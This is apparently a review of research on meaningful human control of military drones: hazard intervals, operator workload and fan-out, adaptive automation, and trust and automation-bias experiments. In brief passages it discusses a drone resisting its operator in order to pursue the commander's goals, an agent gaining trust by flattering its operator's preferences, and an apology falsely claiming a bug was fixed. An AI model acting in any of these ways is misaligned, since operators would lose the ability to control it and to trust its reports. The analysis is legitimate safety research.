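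If the hazard has a constant rate h and people accept a probability p, the interval is −ln(1−p)/h. As an illustration, suppose the drone enters the hazard state on average once in a thousand hours (h = 0.001 per hour) and the accepted probability is one in ten thousand (p = 0.0001). The interval is then about six minutes.

That probability of one in ten thousand applies to each six-minute interval, not to the whole mission. A 100-hour mission has a thousand such intervals, so the chance of at least one hazard state is about 9.5%. A commander who heard only the per-interval figure would greatly underestimate the mission's risk.

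The assumption of a constant rate also implies that the next six minutes are equally dangerous whether the operator looked at the drone a moment ago or yesterday. Looking can end a hazard state before it leads to harm, but it does not make the next one less likely unless the operator changes something. In practice, looking probably does reduce the risk, because the operator can correct the drone's instructions when the situation has changed. The risk then grows as the instructions go out of date and falls when the operator updates them.

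Miller suggests that distance from the expected context might be a better measure than time. This is worth taking seriously because time matters mainly by giving conditions a chance to change. An operator with a six-minute timer would check a drone over empty desert ten times in an hour, though it may be as safe at the end as at the start. The same operator could miss a wedding party turning onto a quiet road beneath another drone, which can make that drone dangerous within two minutes. Under Miller's alternative, the operator would attend to whichever drone was furthest from the conditions that people had planned for.

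Someone would then have to define the distance between the plan and the current situation. The number of people in view, the weather and the quality of the radio link are easy to compare with the plan, but the meaning of a scene is harder. Software that counts twenty people where the plan allowed for thirty will report that all is normal, even if the twenty are carrying a coffin. Elapsed time is a crude substitute for change, but a system can reliably detect that six minutes have passed. A cautious designer would set limits on both distance and time, and have the system call the operator when either is reached.

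### Estimating rare harms

Both versions need a value for h, which is hard to get when the hazard is rare. If testers fly the drone for 3,000 hours (about four months of continuous flying) and never see the hazard state, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about one in 1,000 hours. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours, they would need about 300,000 hours without seeing the hazard state, which would take a single drone 34 years. A fleet would accumulate those hours sooner, but if the software were updated partway through, the earlier hours might no longer count.

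Simulation is cheaper than live testing, and an AI system can fly thousands of simulated missions overnight, but it will face only the unexpected events that someone thought to include. Enemies are a bigger problem for the estimate, because once they learn what confuses the drone, they will do it more often. The rate of confusion measured in peacetime could therefore be accurate for the test range but far too low for war.

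People also have to agree on what counts as a hazard state. A lawyer might count only cases where the drone could fire unlawfully, while residents might count every minute it films their bedrooms. If the broader definition makes hazard states ten times as common, the illustrative interval shrinks from six minutes to 36 seconds. A single interval would therefore hide a disagreement about values in what looks like a purely technical figure. It would be better to calculate a separate interval for each kind of hazard and publish the definitions, so that readers can see which ones they disagree with.

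### Hazards, crews and changing habits

Moral hazard analysis is a proposed method for finding those states. It is modeled on the hazard analysis that safety engineers do, in which they list the dangerous states a system could reach, trace how it could get there, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and look for safeguards. A moral hazard analysis would do the same for states in which the system might wrong someone. The name is unfortunate, since economists use "moral hazard" for the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

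For example, a drone's software might label farmers as fighters because they are carrying long tools. The analysis would trace this to the training images and to a display that shows the operator the label before the picture. One safeguard is to show the picture first. Testers could then show operators clips of farmers and fighters in both formats and count the mistakes. The analysis produces questions that an experiment can answer, but it doesn't measure control by itself, and it will miss any hazard that no one on the panel thinks of.

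Cummings wanted militaries to certify the human-machine team instead of requiring meaningful human control, but a ministry could also use certification to check for control. Testers would run crews through simulated missions and plant errors in the machine's advice, such as a school marked as a barracks. They would record how many errors each crew caught in time and how often it overruled good advice. The second count is necessary because a crew could catch every error by rejecting all advice.

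The test would probably involve few crews. If all twenty of twenty crews pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at 95% confidence. Certifying each crew separately, as airlines do with pilots in simulators, avoids generalising from a small sample but costs more.

A certificate can also go out of date even if the crew and software stay the same, because people adapt to the machine. Operators who check every recommendation in their first week may check only one in ten after six months without a mistake. A further proposal is therefore to reassess control continuously. Boardman and McNeish want this done quickly during operations as the surroundings, the command structure and adaptive AI systems change, though they admit that it will be challenging in the field.

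Some of the data would be easy to collect, because the system can log how long operators look at a recommendation before approving it and how often they reject one. A fall in average viewing time from nine seconds to two might mean that operators have become skilled or that they have stopped reading. To find out which, the unit would have to plant errors again, preferably in a simulator, since a planted error during a real mission could get someone killed.

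### Several people and several drones

These measures mostly concern one operator or one crew at a time. *Team Metrics* (van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the panel's 2024 symposium, covers several people controlling several drones. The researchers, from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, TNO and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, expect future forces to combine many different systems, with some decisions made centrally and others locally. They call for "distributed metrics of teaming, coordination, and readiness", partly for efficiency and partly to make sure that somebody is adequately overseeing the machines.

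Measuring each person separately would not be enough, as a hypothetical case shows. Three operators share nine drones, and each checks every drone on their own screen every three minutes. Then one operator passes a drone to a colleague, who is talking to headquarters and doesn't notice. Both have perfect records for the drones they believe are theirs, but the drone that was handed over flies for fifteen minutes with no one watching. A team measure could record the longest time that any drone went unwatched. Coordination might be measured by the share of handovers that the receiving operator confirmed, and readiness by whether that operator had the capacity to take on another drone.

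Even that measure would show only that someone looked. It would be useful for measuring neglect, but two operators can confirm a handover promptly and still share the same wrong idea of what the drone is doing.

### What the operator understands

The most serious objection to ethical neglect tolerance is that it measures only the machine. A weapon that almost never entered a hazard state would have a very high tolerance even if its operator were asleep. The measure estimates how soon a person needs to look again, but not whether they will understand what they see or be able to do anything about it, both of which the 2019 definition requires.

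Testers need a separate measure of understanding, such as the situational awareness metrics that Nordic Defence Sector lists among HFM-330's methods. One established technique is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator where things are and what will happen next. HFM-330's draft requirements add a more demanding standard, that operators should get the information to understand the likely future situation in which the system will act without supervision. Testers could ask an operator in a simulator to predict what a drone will do over the next ten minutes, let it run, and compare the prediction with what it did. A wrong prediction would show that the operator had less control than they thought.

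Researchers on automated driving have tried to score people's control more directly. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes a model that he and colleagues published in 2024. It divides the driving system into driver, vehicle and traffic environment, and scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. The model is based on the Delft philosophers' tracing condition, so it at least measures the right thing. Researchers still need to check the scores against what drivers do when the car makes a mistake, and a military version would have to cover commanders and planners as well as operators. Calvert thinks the concept of meaningful human control still lacks explicit enough guidance for use in safety-critical systems.

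TNO's 2025 pandemic experiment measured control with participants. Triage is a sensible place to start because researchers can ask people beforehand which patients should come first, then check whether their decisions with the AI match. A mismatch would not always mean lost control, since a good argument from the AI can change someone's mind. Researchers would have to ask participants afterwards whether they stood by the decision, and preferably ask again once they had seen what the AI got wrong.

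## Experiments on operator workload

Researchers can also use neglect tolerance, the time a robot can go without attention, to estimate how many robots one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich call this number the fan-out and calculate it as (neglect tolerance + interaction time) / interaction time, where interaction time is how long the operator spends on one robot at a time. For drones with a neglect tolerance of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, the fan-out is (60 + 20) / 20 = 4. After spending 20 seconds on one drone, the operator has 60 seconds to attend to the other three.

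Controlled studies have found several reasons why operators fall short of the best case of four, and a few ways automation can help.

### Why the real number is lower

The formula assumes that the drones need help one after another. In practice, two may need it at once, and at other times none will. The table shows what queueing theory predicts if both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 60 and 20 seconds, and the operator can help only one drone at a time.

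| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Share of time a drone spends waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 5 seconds | 6% |
| 3 | 65% | 12 seconds | 13% |
| 4 | 79% | 21 seconds | 21% |
| 5 | 89% | 32 seconds | 29% |

With four drones, the operator has nothing to do for a fifth of the time, yet drones still wait an average of 21 seconds for help. This is a small delay if a drone circles while it waits, but a drone that keeps flying towards a village could do a lot of harm in that time.

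Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) examined these delays for Boeing in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Cummings later spoke at the Berlin workshop. In a 2008 article, she and Mitchell gave three reasons why a vehicle has to wait. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, may need time to work out again what the waiting one was doing, or may not have noticed that it needs help.

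Their work adds waiting time to interaction time, so fan-out becomes neglect tolerance / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1. If each of the drones above waits ten seconds in the queue and another ten because the operator hasn't noticed it, the fan-out falls from 4 to 60/40 + 1 = 2.5, or two drones in practice.

Cummings and Mitchell found in a simulation that accounting for the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of vehicles one person could control by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators not noticing that a vehicle needed them. The researchers also looked at highly automated vehicles that go ahead unless the operator objects, which should leave few vehicles in the queue. Operators' loss of awareness still cut the predicted number by 36%. A designer who wants one person to supervise more vehicles may therefore gain more from a display that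 makes it obvious when a vehicle needs attention than from faster controls.

### What operators managed in simulators

Operating a drone involves flying it, navigating, and managing the mission and its sensors. One person can handle several drones only if software does most of the flying and navigating. Published estimates of how many drones one person can then handle range from four or five to about a dozen.

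Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one and then two simulated drones while searching for targets and watching for system failures. Some pilots had an autopilot, some had audible alerts, and some had neither. Both aids improved overall performance. The alerts helped pilots spot failures and complete the mission, but only the autopilot also helped them find targets, presumably because flying no longer took up their visual attention.

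Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) gave 42 US Navy personnel 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles to supervise. The missiles flew by themselves, and the operator had to redirect them when urgent new targets appeared. With 16 missiles, operators did significantly worse on three performance measures and knew less about the situation. The researchers concluded that performance drops markedly once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. In the queueing example, adding a fourth drone takes the operator past 70%, so the comfortable number is three, although the simple formula gives four.

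More automation does not always help operators with the most important part of their job. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, reviewed this research for the US Army. Chen and Barnes also ran experiments on RoboLeader, a software agent that plans routes for a team of robots. People supervising eight robots found fewer targets, were less aware of the situation and reported a higher workload than people supervising four. RoboLeader shortened missions by about 13%, but its users did not find more targets in the video.

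Laboratories in HFM-170's member nations tested some of the interfaces the group demonstrated. Canada's defence research agency studied crews of three who controlled several drones from the back of a maritime patrol aircraft. Software agents adjusted the displays and took over some tasks. With the agents switched on, crews finished critical tasks sooner, reported a lower workload and understood the mission situation better. In Germany, researchers at the armed forces university in Munich had a helicopter commander guide three drones by giving them tasks, such as scouting a landing site, instead of a list of points to fly to.

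HFM-247, the successor to HFM-170 on teaming, involved 20 scientists from seven nations and drew on ten national technical activities. These ranged from software agents to complete control stations, so their results do not yield a single estimate of workload. In the American IMPACT project, which had the most vehicles, one operator used ready-made plays to defend a base with a dozen simulated air, ground and sea vehicles.

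*Human-Autonomy Teaming*, NASA's contribution, describes a simulation in which participants followed airliners from NASA's ground station for flight planning, with the teaming features on in some sessions and off in others. Participants preferred the station with the features, and said the features reduced their workload and gave them enough information to do the job.

These are opinions, and people can like a display that does not improve their decisions. NASA also turned on several features at once, so the comparison cannot show whether the explanations, the two-way communication or a better layout made the difference. The Canadian result has the same weakness. A navy deciding which feature to buy would need an experiment that added them one at a time.

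### Too little to do

An operator with very little work may stop paying attention. The evaluator of HFM-300, the panel's 2018 symposium on teaming, argued that people become inattentive when they passively supervise a machine and stay engaged when they actively team with it. On this view, automating every task the machine can do is a mistake, even if workload scores improve.

The best support for the first half of this argument comes from air traffic control. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2001) compared controllers who actively directed simulated traffic with controllers who only monitored aircraft that kept themselves apart. In heavy traffic, those who only monitored were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft. They were experienced professionals, so lack of skill does not explain the difference.

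Cummings and colleagues (2013) tested boredom more directly. Their participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, during which the system required their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted for almost half the time. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The other, whose score was second best and only 1% behind the best, was distracted for almost a third. He looked away and came back regularly, just often enough to help the automation when required.

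Inattention is therefore common, but it did less damage than one would expect from the evaluator's argument, at least among people who had a routine for checking. The routine worked because a short delay in responding to the simulated events was acceptable, so it would be a poor defence against a missile that arrived between two checks.

Neither experiment tests the claim about teaming. Metzger and Parasuraman's active controllers did the work themselves rather than sharing it with a machine. The experiments show that people stay more alert when they have real work to do, and a well-designed tool can provide that as well as a "teammate" can. To test the claim, researchers would have to give two groups the same amount of work, with one group supervising the software and the other working as its partner.

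Testers would also need a fair measure of success. A British study in the symposium's proceedings examined how to measure team effectiveness, which is hard because a very good machine can produce a high team score while its human partner contributes nothing. If a crew and its software find 95 of 100 targets, testers can't judge the crew's contribution until they know how many the software finds alone. If it finds 96 alone, the crew is slightly lowering the score, even if its members feel engaged.

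### Shifting work between person and machine

Operators can have too much to do and then too little within the same hour, so researchers have tried letting the division of work between operator and system change during a mission. In *adaptive* automation, the system automatically takes over tasks and gives them back, whereas *adjustable* automation lets the operator choose when this happens.

An adaptive system needs a trigger. The simplest is an event, such as a fourth drone entering the area. Other triggers are a fall in the operator's performance, signs of strain in heart or brain activity, and a departure from the operator's normal behaviour. The Munich researchers studied departures from normal behaviour by comparing operators' eye movements and use of the controls with models of how they usually did a task.

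Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser (2009) tested automation that was triggered by poor performance. Participants identified targets in pictures from drones, planned routes for ground robots, answered radio messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, they did everything by hand. In another, software always helped them identify the targets. In the third, it helped only if they had been missing too many changes on the map. Both kinds of help were better than none, but help given only when needed led to better detection of changes and a lower workload than constant help.

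Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell (2007) used physiological signals to decide when to help operators of a simulated drone. A neural network learned to recognise when each operator was under high mental load, and the system then made the task easier. Performance improved more than it did when the same help came at random times, which shows that the timing of the help mattered, as well as the amount. It also improved more when the researchers set the level of difficulty that triggered the help separately for each person than when they used a group average.

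Letting operators choose the level of automation gives them another task. Brian Kidwell, Gloria Calhoun and colleagues (2012) compared this approach with one in which the system sets the level, using people who supervised several simulated vehicles. Participants who set the level themselves reported a higher workload but noticed more changes and were more confident in their decisions. For meaningful human control, these benefits may outweigh the added workload, so judging the two systems by workload alone could lead a designer to pick the wrong one.

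In both, the risk is greatest when the system returns a task to the operator. For example, a system might take over target identification because an operator is missing things. With less to do, the operator recovers, so the system returns the task. By then several boats have moved and two have changed labels, but the operator remembers the picture from ten minutes ago. Their performance falls again, and the system takes the task away. An adaptive system can keep switching like this, and at each handover someone has an outdated picture.

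Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments on how much to automate. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also left people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. An operator who takes over from a machine that has been choosing actions is therefore likely to need time before choosing well.

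*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), a report on a two-year US Army project, examines how handoffs and the automation's transparency affect pilots' workload, awareness and trust. A sensible precaution is to use separate triggers for taking work from the operator and giving it back. For example, the system might take over a task as soon as the operator falls behind, but return it only after showing what has changed and getting the operator's confirmation.

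### Measuring workload in the field

A system that reacts to workload has to measure it, and this is much harder on a march than at a desk. The panel's task group HFM-319 studied the problem for soldiers in the field and published its report in March 2025. According to the STO's announcement, which the Turkish Ministry of National Defence reproduced, the report should help military practitioners monitor and manage the mental demands on their troops.

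The group assessed seventeen measures of cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes. Researchers can ask people how hard they are working, test how well they do a second task at the same time, or record signals such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity. Each method can mislead, because a questionnaire interrupts the job, a second task adds to the load it is supposed to measure, and pupils also respond to light.

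Cognitive load was hardest to measure in highly mobile exercises. Heart rate rises when a soldier makes a difficult decision, but also when the soldier runs uphill, and brain sensors on the scalp also pick up signals from the jaw and neck muscles. Hollands, Albentosa and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cognitive Load on the Soldier*, still see a need for measures that work in extreme environments and when soldiers are moving fast. They expect better sensors and AI-based analysis to make measurement more reliable in the near future, but want further research to validate the results.

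Adaptive automation is more feasible for an operator seated in a control station than for an infantry soldier with a robot. In the station, the system can track the operator's eyes and compare their heart rate with a resting value. For the soldier, a simple event trigger, such as the number of robots signaling for help, may work better than a physiological one.

Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes exercises with real vehicles at US military training sites built to resemble towns. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, studied trained commanders who each chose a play for the swarm and made small adjustments, "like a quarterback would in the NFL". The commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes.

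In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, the researchers also estimated the commanders' workload from physiological sensors. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions. Asking the commanders about their workload every ten minutes could easily have missed those peaks.

The result is impressive as evidence that a commander can run a mission, but it doesn't show whether the commander controls each vehicle. A commander who divides an hour equally among 100 vehicles can give each one 36 seconds of attention. That may be plenty for robots that look for open doors, but it would be a very weak safeguard if each robot could fire a weapon.

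### Newer AI support and the reach of the results

Recent experiments have moved from studying aids for a single task to studying aids that help a whole team share its work. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, 28 military personnel completed ten missions in a realistic combat simulator. Their "cognitive efficiency", the balance between performance and workload, was higher in missions where a decision-support system told them when to switch tasks and let them reallocate work flexibly.

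Efficiency is a useful measure for an army whose crews must work through a long day, but it can hide a drop in performance. If a crew's score fell from 90 to 85 while its workload fell from 60 to 40, most ways of combining the two would count that as an improvement. The five lost points might reflect a misidentified vehicle, so a commander would want to see the performance and workload scores separately.

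More capable AI agents also make fan-out harder to interpret. Suppose an agent can plan and run a surveillance mission for an hour without help. If the operator still spends 20 seconds on it, the fan-out is (3,600 + 20) / 20 = 181. But an operator can only glance at a summary in 20 seconds, which is too little time to judge an hour of decisions. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the fan-out is seven. As agents get better, how many of them one person can supervise will depend less on how often they need help and more on how thoroughly someone ought to check their work.

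A small sample, such as 28 people, can be enough to detect a large average difference in these experiments when everyone tries both systems, because each person serves as their own comparison. The direction of such a result is fairly reliable when several laboratories find the same thing, as they have for the benefits of reducing an overloaded operator's tasks.

The absolute numbers transfer far less well to real operations. A navy can learn little about controlling twelve boats in a crowded strait from an experiment with twelve simulated missiles that fly themselves. Simulator sessions are usually short, the participants know that nobody will die, and the software typically fails only when the researchers make it fail. Most of these differences probably make the simulator's estimate too high, though experienced crews might do better than volunteers who learned the task that morning.

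Averages also hide the weaker operators, who matter most for safety. Suppose operators can handle twelve vehicles on average, with a standard deviation of three. About one operator in six could not manage nine. A sample of 28 would include only four or five such people, too few to learn much about how they fail. An armed force that sets its crew sizes by the average operator will overload many of those below the average. It should therefore test its own crews at the end of a long shift and plan for the weaker ones.

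## Experiments on trust, transparency and over-reliance

Even operators who have enough time for every vehicle must decide when to believe the vehicles' reports. Militaries have made fatal mistakes both by trusting automated systems too much and by trusting them too little. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute this partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an organisational habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Data from the ship's combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, took it for an attacking fighter. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*,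 use this as an example of people rejecting correct information from a machine.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the operator's willingness to depend on the machine. Reliance is what the operator does. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, meaning how well it performs this task in these conditions. An overloaded operator may follow a classifier she distrusts because she has no time to look at the pictures herself. Her colleague may trust it completely but check every label because the rules require it. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for recording decisions, which fall into four groups:

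| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator follows it** | Correct use | Over-reliance (automation bias) |
| **The operator rejects it** | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion) | Correct rejection |

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, but this helps only if the operator can tell which of the system's answers to reject. Suppose software that sorts aircraft into friend and enemy is right 90 times in 100. An operator who always follows it gets 90 right. An operator who follows it 90 times and rejects it ten times at random matches its reliability but gets only about 82 right, because nine of the ten rejected answers were probably correct.

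### What happens when the machine explains itself

Designers hope transparency will help operators tell when to rely on an autonomous system. Much of the American research uses a model by Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues, in which a transparent display should show operators what the agent is trying to do, why, and what to expect next.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested three levels of agent transparency on people who commanded several uncrewed vehicles. Each participant worked with all three levels. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Its recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent. As the display showed more of the agent's reasoning and predictions, participants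 got better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, and their workload and response times did not increase.

Other Army work has produced similar results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports on displays for an infantry robot and for IMPACT, the American base-defence project. More transparency improved team performance and helped users calibrate their trust in the agent more appropriately. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also found that transparency need not add to workload. When they added the agent's uncertainty to the display, trust did not rise further. Showing uncertainty should make people trust some recommendations less, so this result is not a failure.

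A result from NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory looks as good as the previous one but is weaker evidence. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots find new landing sites for simulated aircraft, with six aircraft in each of six scenarios. A program recommended an airport. Depending on the scenario, it gave no explanation, the probability of landing successfully, or the probability and the reasons for it. With more explanation, the pilots trusted the program more, agreed with it more often and checked the underlying weather reports and airport charts less.

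Sadler and colleagues take this as confirmation that transparency helps people rely on automation. But the program always recommended the best option its risk calculation could find. Some of those options had only a 40% to 65% chance of landing at the first attempt, but the alternatives were worse, so the pilots had no bad recommendations to catch. The data would have been the same whether the explanations improved the pilots' judgment or merely made them compliant. The drop in checking would be welcome only if the program never erred.

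NASA's ground station for flight planning used the same program, but its teaming features did more than explain the program's recommendations. In one example with a sick passenger on board, the program ranked Cheyenne above Denver, which was closer, because Cheyenne's trauma centre was only three nautical miles from the airport. The operator could see this reason, give flying time more weight and run the ranking again. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues compared the station with and without these features in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. Four airline dispatchers and two pilots each followed up to 30 aircraft for 50 minutes in each condition.

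With the features on, participants were more confident that they had chosen suitable airports (7.83 against 6.33 on a nine-point scale). Their stated willingness to rely on the program without hesitation barely changed (5.67 against 5.17). These ratings cannot show whether the diversions were better, because people can be more confident in a worse decision.

Workload ratings taken during the task were lower with the features (1.7 against 2.3). Shively (2017), in *Tech Activity Update*, a presentation to HFM-247, calls the difference marginally significant (p = .07). *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (2017) also found lower workload in a dispatcher simulation, but participants took longer to send changes of flight plan to the aircraft. Such a delay is usually acceptable when an airliner is looking for another airport, but not when a ship is under missile attack. *Human-Autonomy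 Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, NASA's chapter for the group, mentions potential disadvantages of teaming as well as advantages.

Shively also described a study then under way on whether an apology restores trust after a bad recommendation. NASA planned to give 24 participants one of two kinds of apology. The fuller kind added a promise, one version of which read, "The bug has been fixed and I will perform better this time." If an apology restores operators' trust but nobody has fixed the bug, their trust is less well calibrated than it was before the apology.

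The most sharply conflicting results come from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. In the experiment, 24 US Army aviators handled four simulated tasks at once while software estimated their workload and offered or imposed automation. Compared with opaque displays, displays that explained the automation's state and reasons increased the pilots' workload, left them with a poorer understanding of the situation, and did not significantly raise their trust. The researchers recommend hiding the explanations by default and showing them on demand or in selected phases of a mission.

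The results may differ because the explanations served different purposes. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people had to choose between two plans, and the reasons helped them choose. The aviators were reading about a change in the automation while several other tasks needed their attention. They did worst when the display was transparent and the software forced the handoff, so they got an explanation for a handoff they could not refuse. This suggests that designers should explain a recommendation when the operator has to decide on it, and otherwise make the explanation available on request. Nobody has tested this rule by giving the same explanation to operators with and without a decision to make.

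### Automation bias in security decisions

Horowitz and Kahn studied over-reliance among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most of these, they gave an answer, then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training, and chose at random whether the advice was correct.

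People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

Half the advice was right, however, so switching was not in itself an error. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI improved their answers in only about half of the switches that changed whether an answer was correct, which is what following the advice blindly would produce when half of it is wrong. For those with the most background, the share was nearly 70%, so they were better at recognising which advice to take.

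The fieldwork dates from 2022, before most people had used a large language model. The curve may have changed since then because the public now has far more experience of AI, though people who use a chatbot every day don't necessarily learn when an aircraft classifier will fail.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture, the cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the survey group in 9.0%.

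Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where its advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's were automation-bias errors, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience with it.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of cases for the cadets and 45.1% for the public, and concludes that people were much more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. The counts make this conclusion doubtful. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so there should have been around 520 easy rounds with advice. The analysis uses 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and had no reason to switch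 would then count as having rejected correct advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and so had good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores partly addresses this difference, but the cadets also answered three years later and all came from one American institution.

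The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser was well tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets had been told. But the two advisers were wrong equally often, and the cadets got no feedback that would have let them find out, so the result shows that they paid attention to a label. Honest labels are therefore important for an army, since a contractor's claim that a system is "extensively tested" may persuade young officers more than it should.

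The "AI" here was a line of text with an answer chosen in advance. The results don't show how well cadets would resist a current AI system, which can discuss the picture, answer objections and argue persuasively for a wrong identification. Officers with twenty years' service may also behave differently, and Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with them and with non-commissioned officers.

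A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This does not necessarily make the more accurate system more dangerous. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its operator catches 80 of them, leaving 20. An improved version makes ten errors, but the operator has stopped looking closely and catches one, leaving nine. Fewer than half as many errors remain, but the operator now catches only 10% of the software's errors instead of 80%, and would be little protection if an enemy found a way to cause such errors deliberately.

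### Chiou and Lee's challenge

All these experiments treat the machine as an adviser whose answers people accept or reject. Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee of Arizona State University argued that this is too narrow in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, at the panel's 2024 symposium. They say that older research on trust assumed supervisory control, in which a person oversees a highly capable machine in a well-defined task. On that assumption, poor reliance is an information problem, and the remedy is to show the operator the right facts at the right time.

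Chiou and Lee think the assumption fails for interactive AI agents in complex settings. People in these settings never have all the information, and some decisions would be hard even if they did. More explanation can then exhaust operators and tempt them to hand the machine both the work and their sense of responsibility for it. Chiou and Lee would therefore study the person and the machine as a pair, looking at how each responds to the other over time.

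What they propose to measure is "responsivity", the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. They have five working criteria:

- *Ability*: the machine has the information, time and components for its task, and gives timely notice when it lacks them.
- *Human-centred*: it anticipates a person's needs and notices when the person has missed a signal.
- *Collaboration*: the division of tasks is clear, and the machine takes the initiative when appropriate.
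- *Contextualisation*: it monitors and interprets changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities.
- *Prioritisation*: it puts shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of the operator's local goals when they conflict.

When smoke blocks a drone's view, a display of its confidence level shows the operator that there is a problem. If the operator is on the radio, a responsive drone would also take that into account, wait a few seconds if the delay is harmless, and suggest another drone for the task. An accuracy score does not measure this kind of help, and AI agents have become much better at such exchanges since 2024.

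The last criterion can conflict with human control. If an operator wants to keep the drone over a wounded soldier and the commander's plan sends it after a convoy, a machine that scores well on prioritisation may resist the operator. The commander may want that, but the software would be deciding which goal the operator and commander share. A machine that learns its operator's preferences could also gain trust by going along with them, without becoming more reliable.

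Responsivity is still a proposal. The team, working on a pilot project for the Pentagon's AI office, first drew up 15 items from its own expertise and grouped them under the five headings. It then searched for supporting studies and selected 315 of the 2,981 titles it found for full review. Chiou and Lee report substantial support and no gaps so far, but the search was built around their own key terms, so it was likely to find studies that used those terms. The planned experiment with participants will be the real test, and it should include wrong advice because the two-by-two table still applies to a conversation. If people accept more wrong advice from a responsive agent than from a blunt one, responsivity has made them easier to mislead.

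*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* presents a testbed for studying how to adjust an AI system's autonomy during a task. It lists responsiveness, reliability and transparency among the factors that matter.

### When the operator knows but cannot act

Researchers often study trust calibration as a way to achieve meaningful human control. Trust calibration contributes to only part of the 2019 definition, which requires time and influence as well as an informed choice.

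An operator whose trust in a system is perfectly calibrated can know how often it is wrong without knowing which of its outputs are wrong. Suppose an air-defence officer knows that one in five of the slow, low-flying targets her software labels hostile is harmless. Checking a target on camera takes 20 seconds, and she has eight. She can accept all the labels and fire on some harmless aircraft, or reject them all and let real attackers through.

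Lack of authority can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation causes the harm, not the operator's bias. Training the operator would not help. In the aircraft-identification experiments, everyone who received advice was free to keep their first answer, so the experiments did not test people who need permission to do so.

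Results from the Army aviators provide some evidence that authority also improves calibration. When they could choose whether to hand over a task, instead of having the software force the handoff, they matched their reliance to the automation better, wasted less attention watching tasks it was already doing, and understood the situation better across the handoff. Having to decide may have made them keep track of what was going on.

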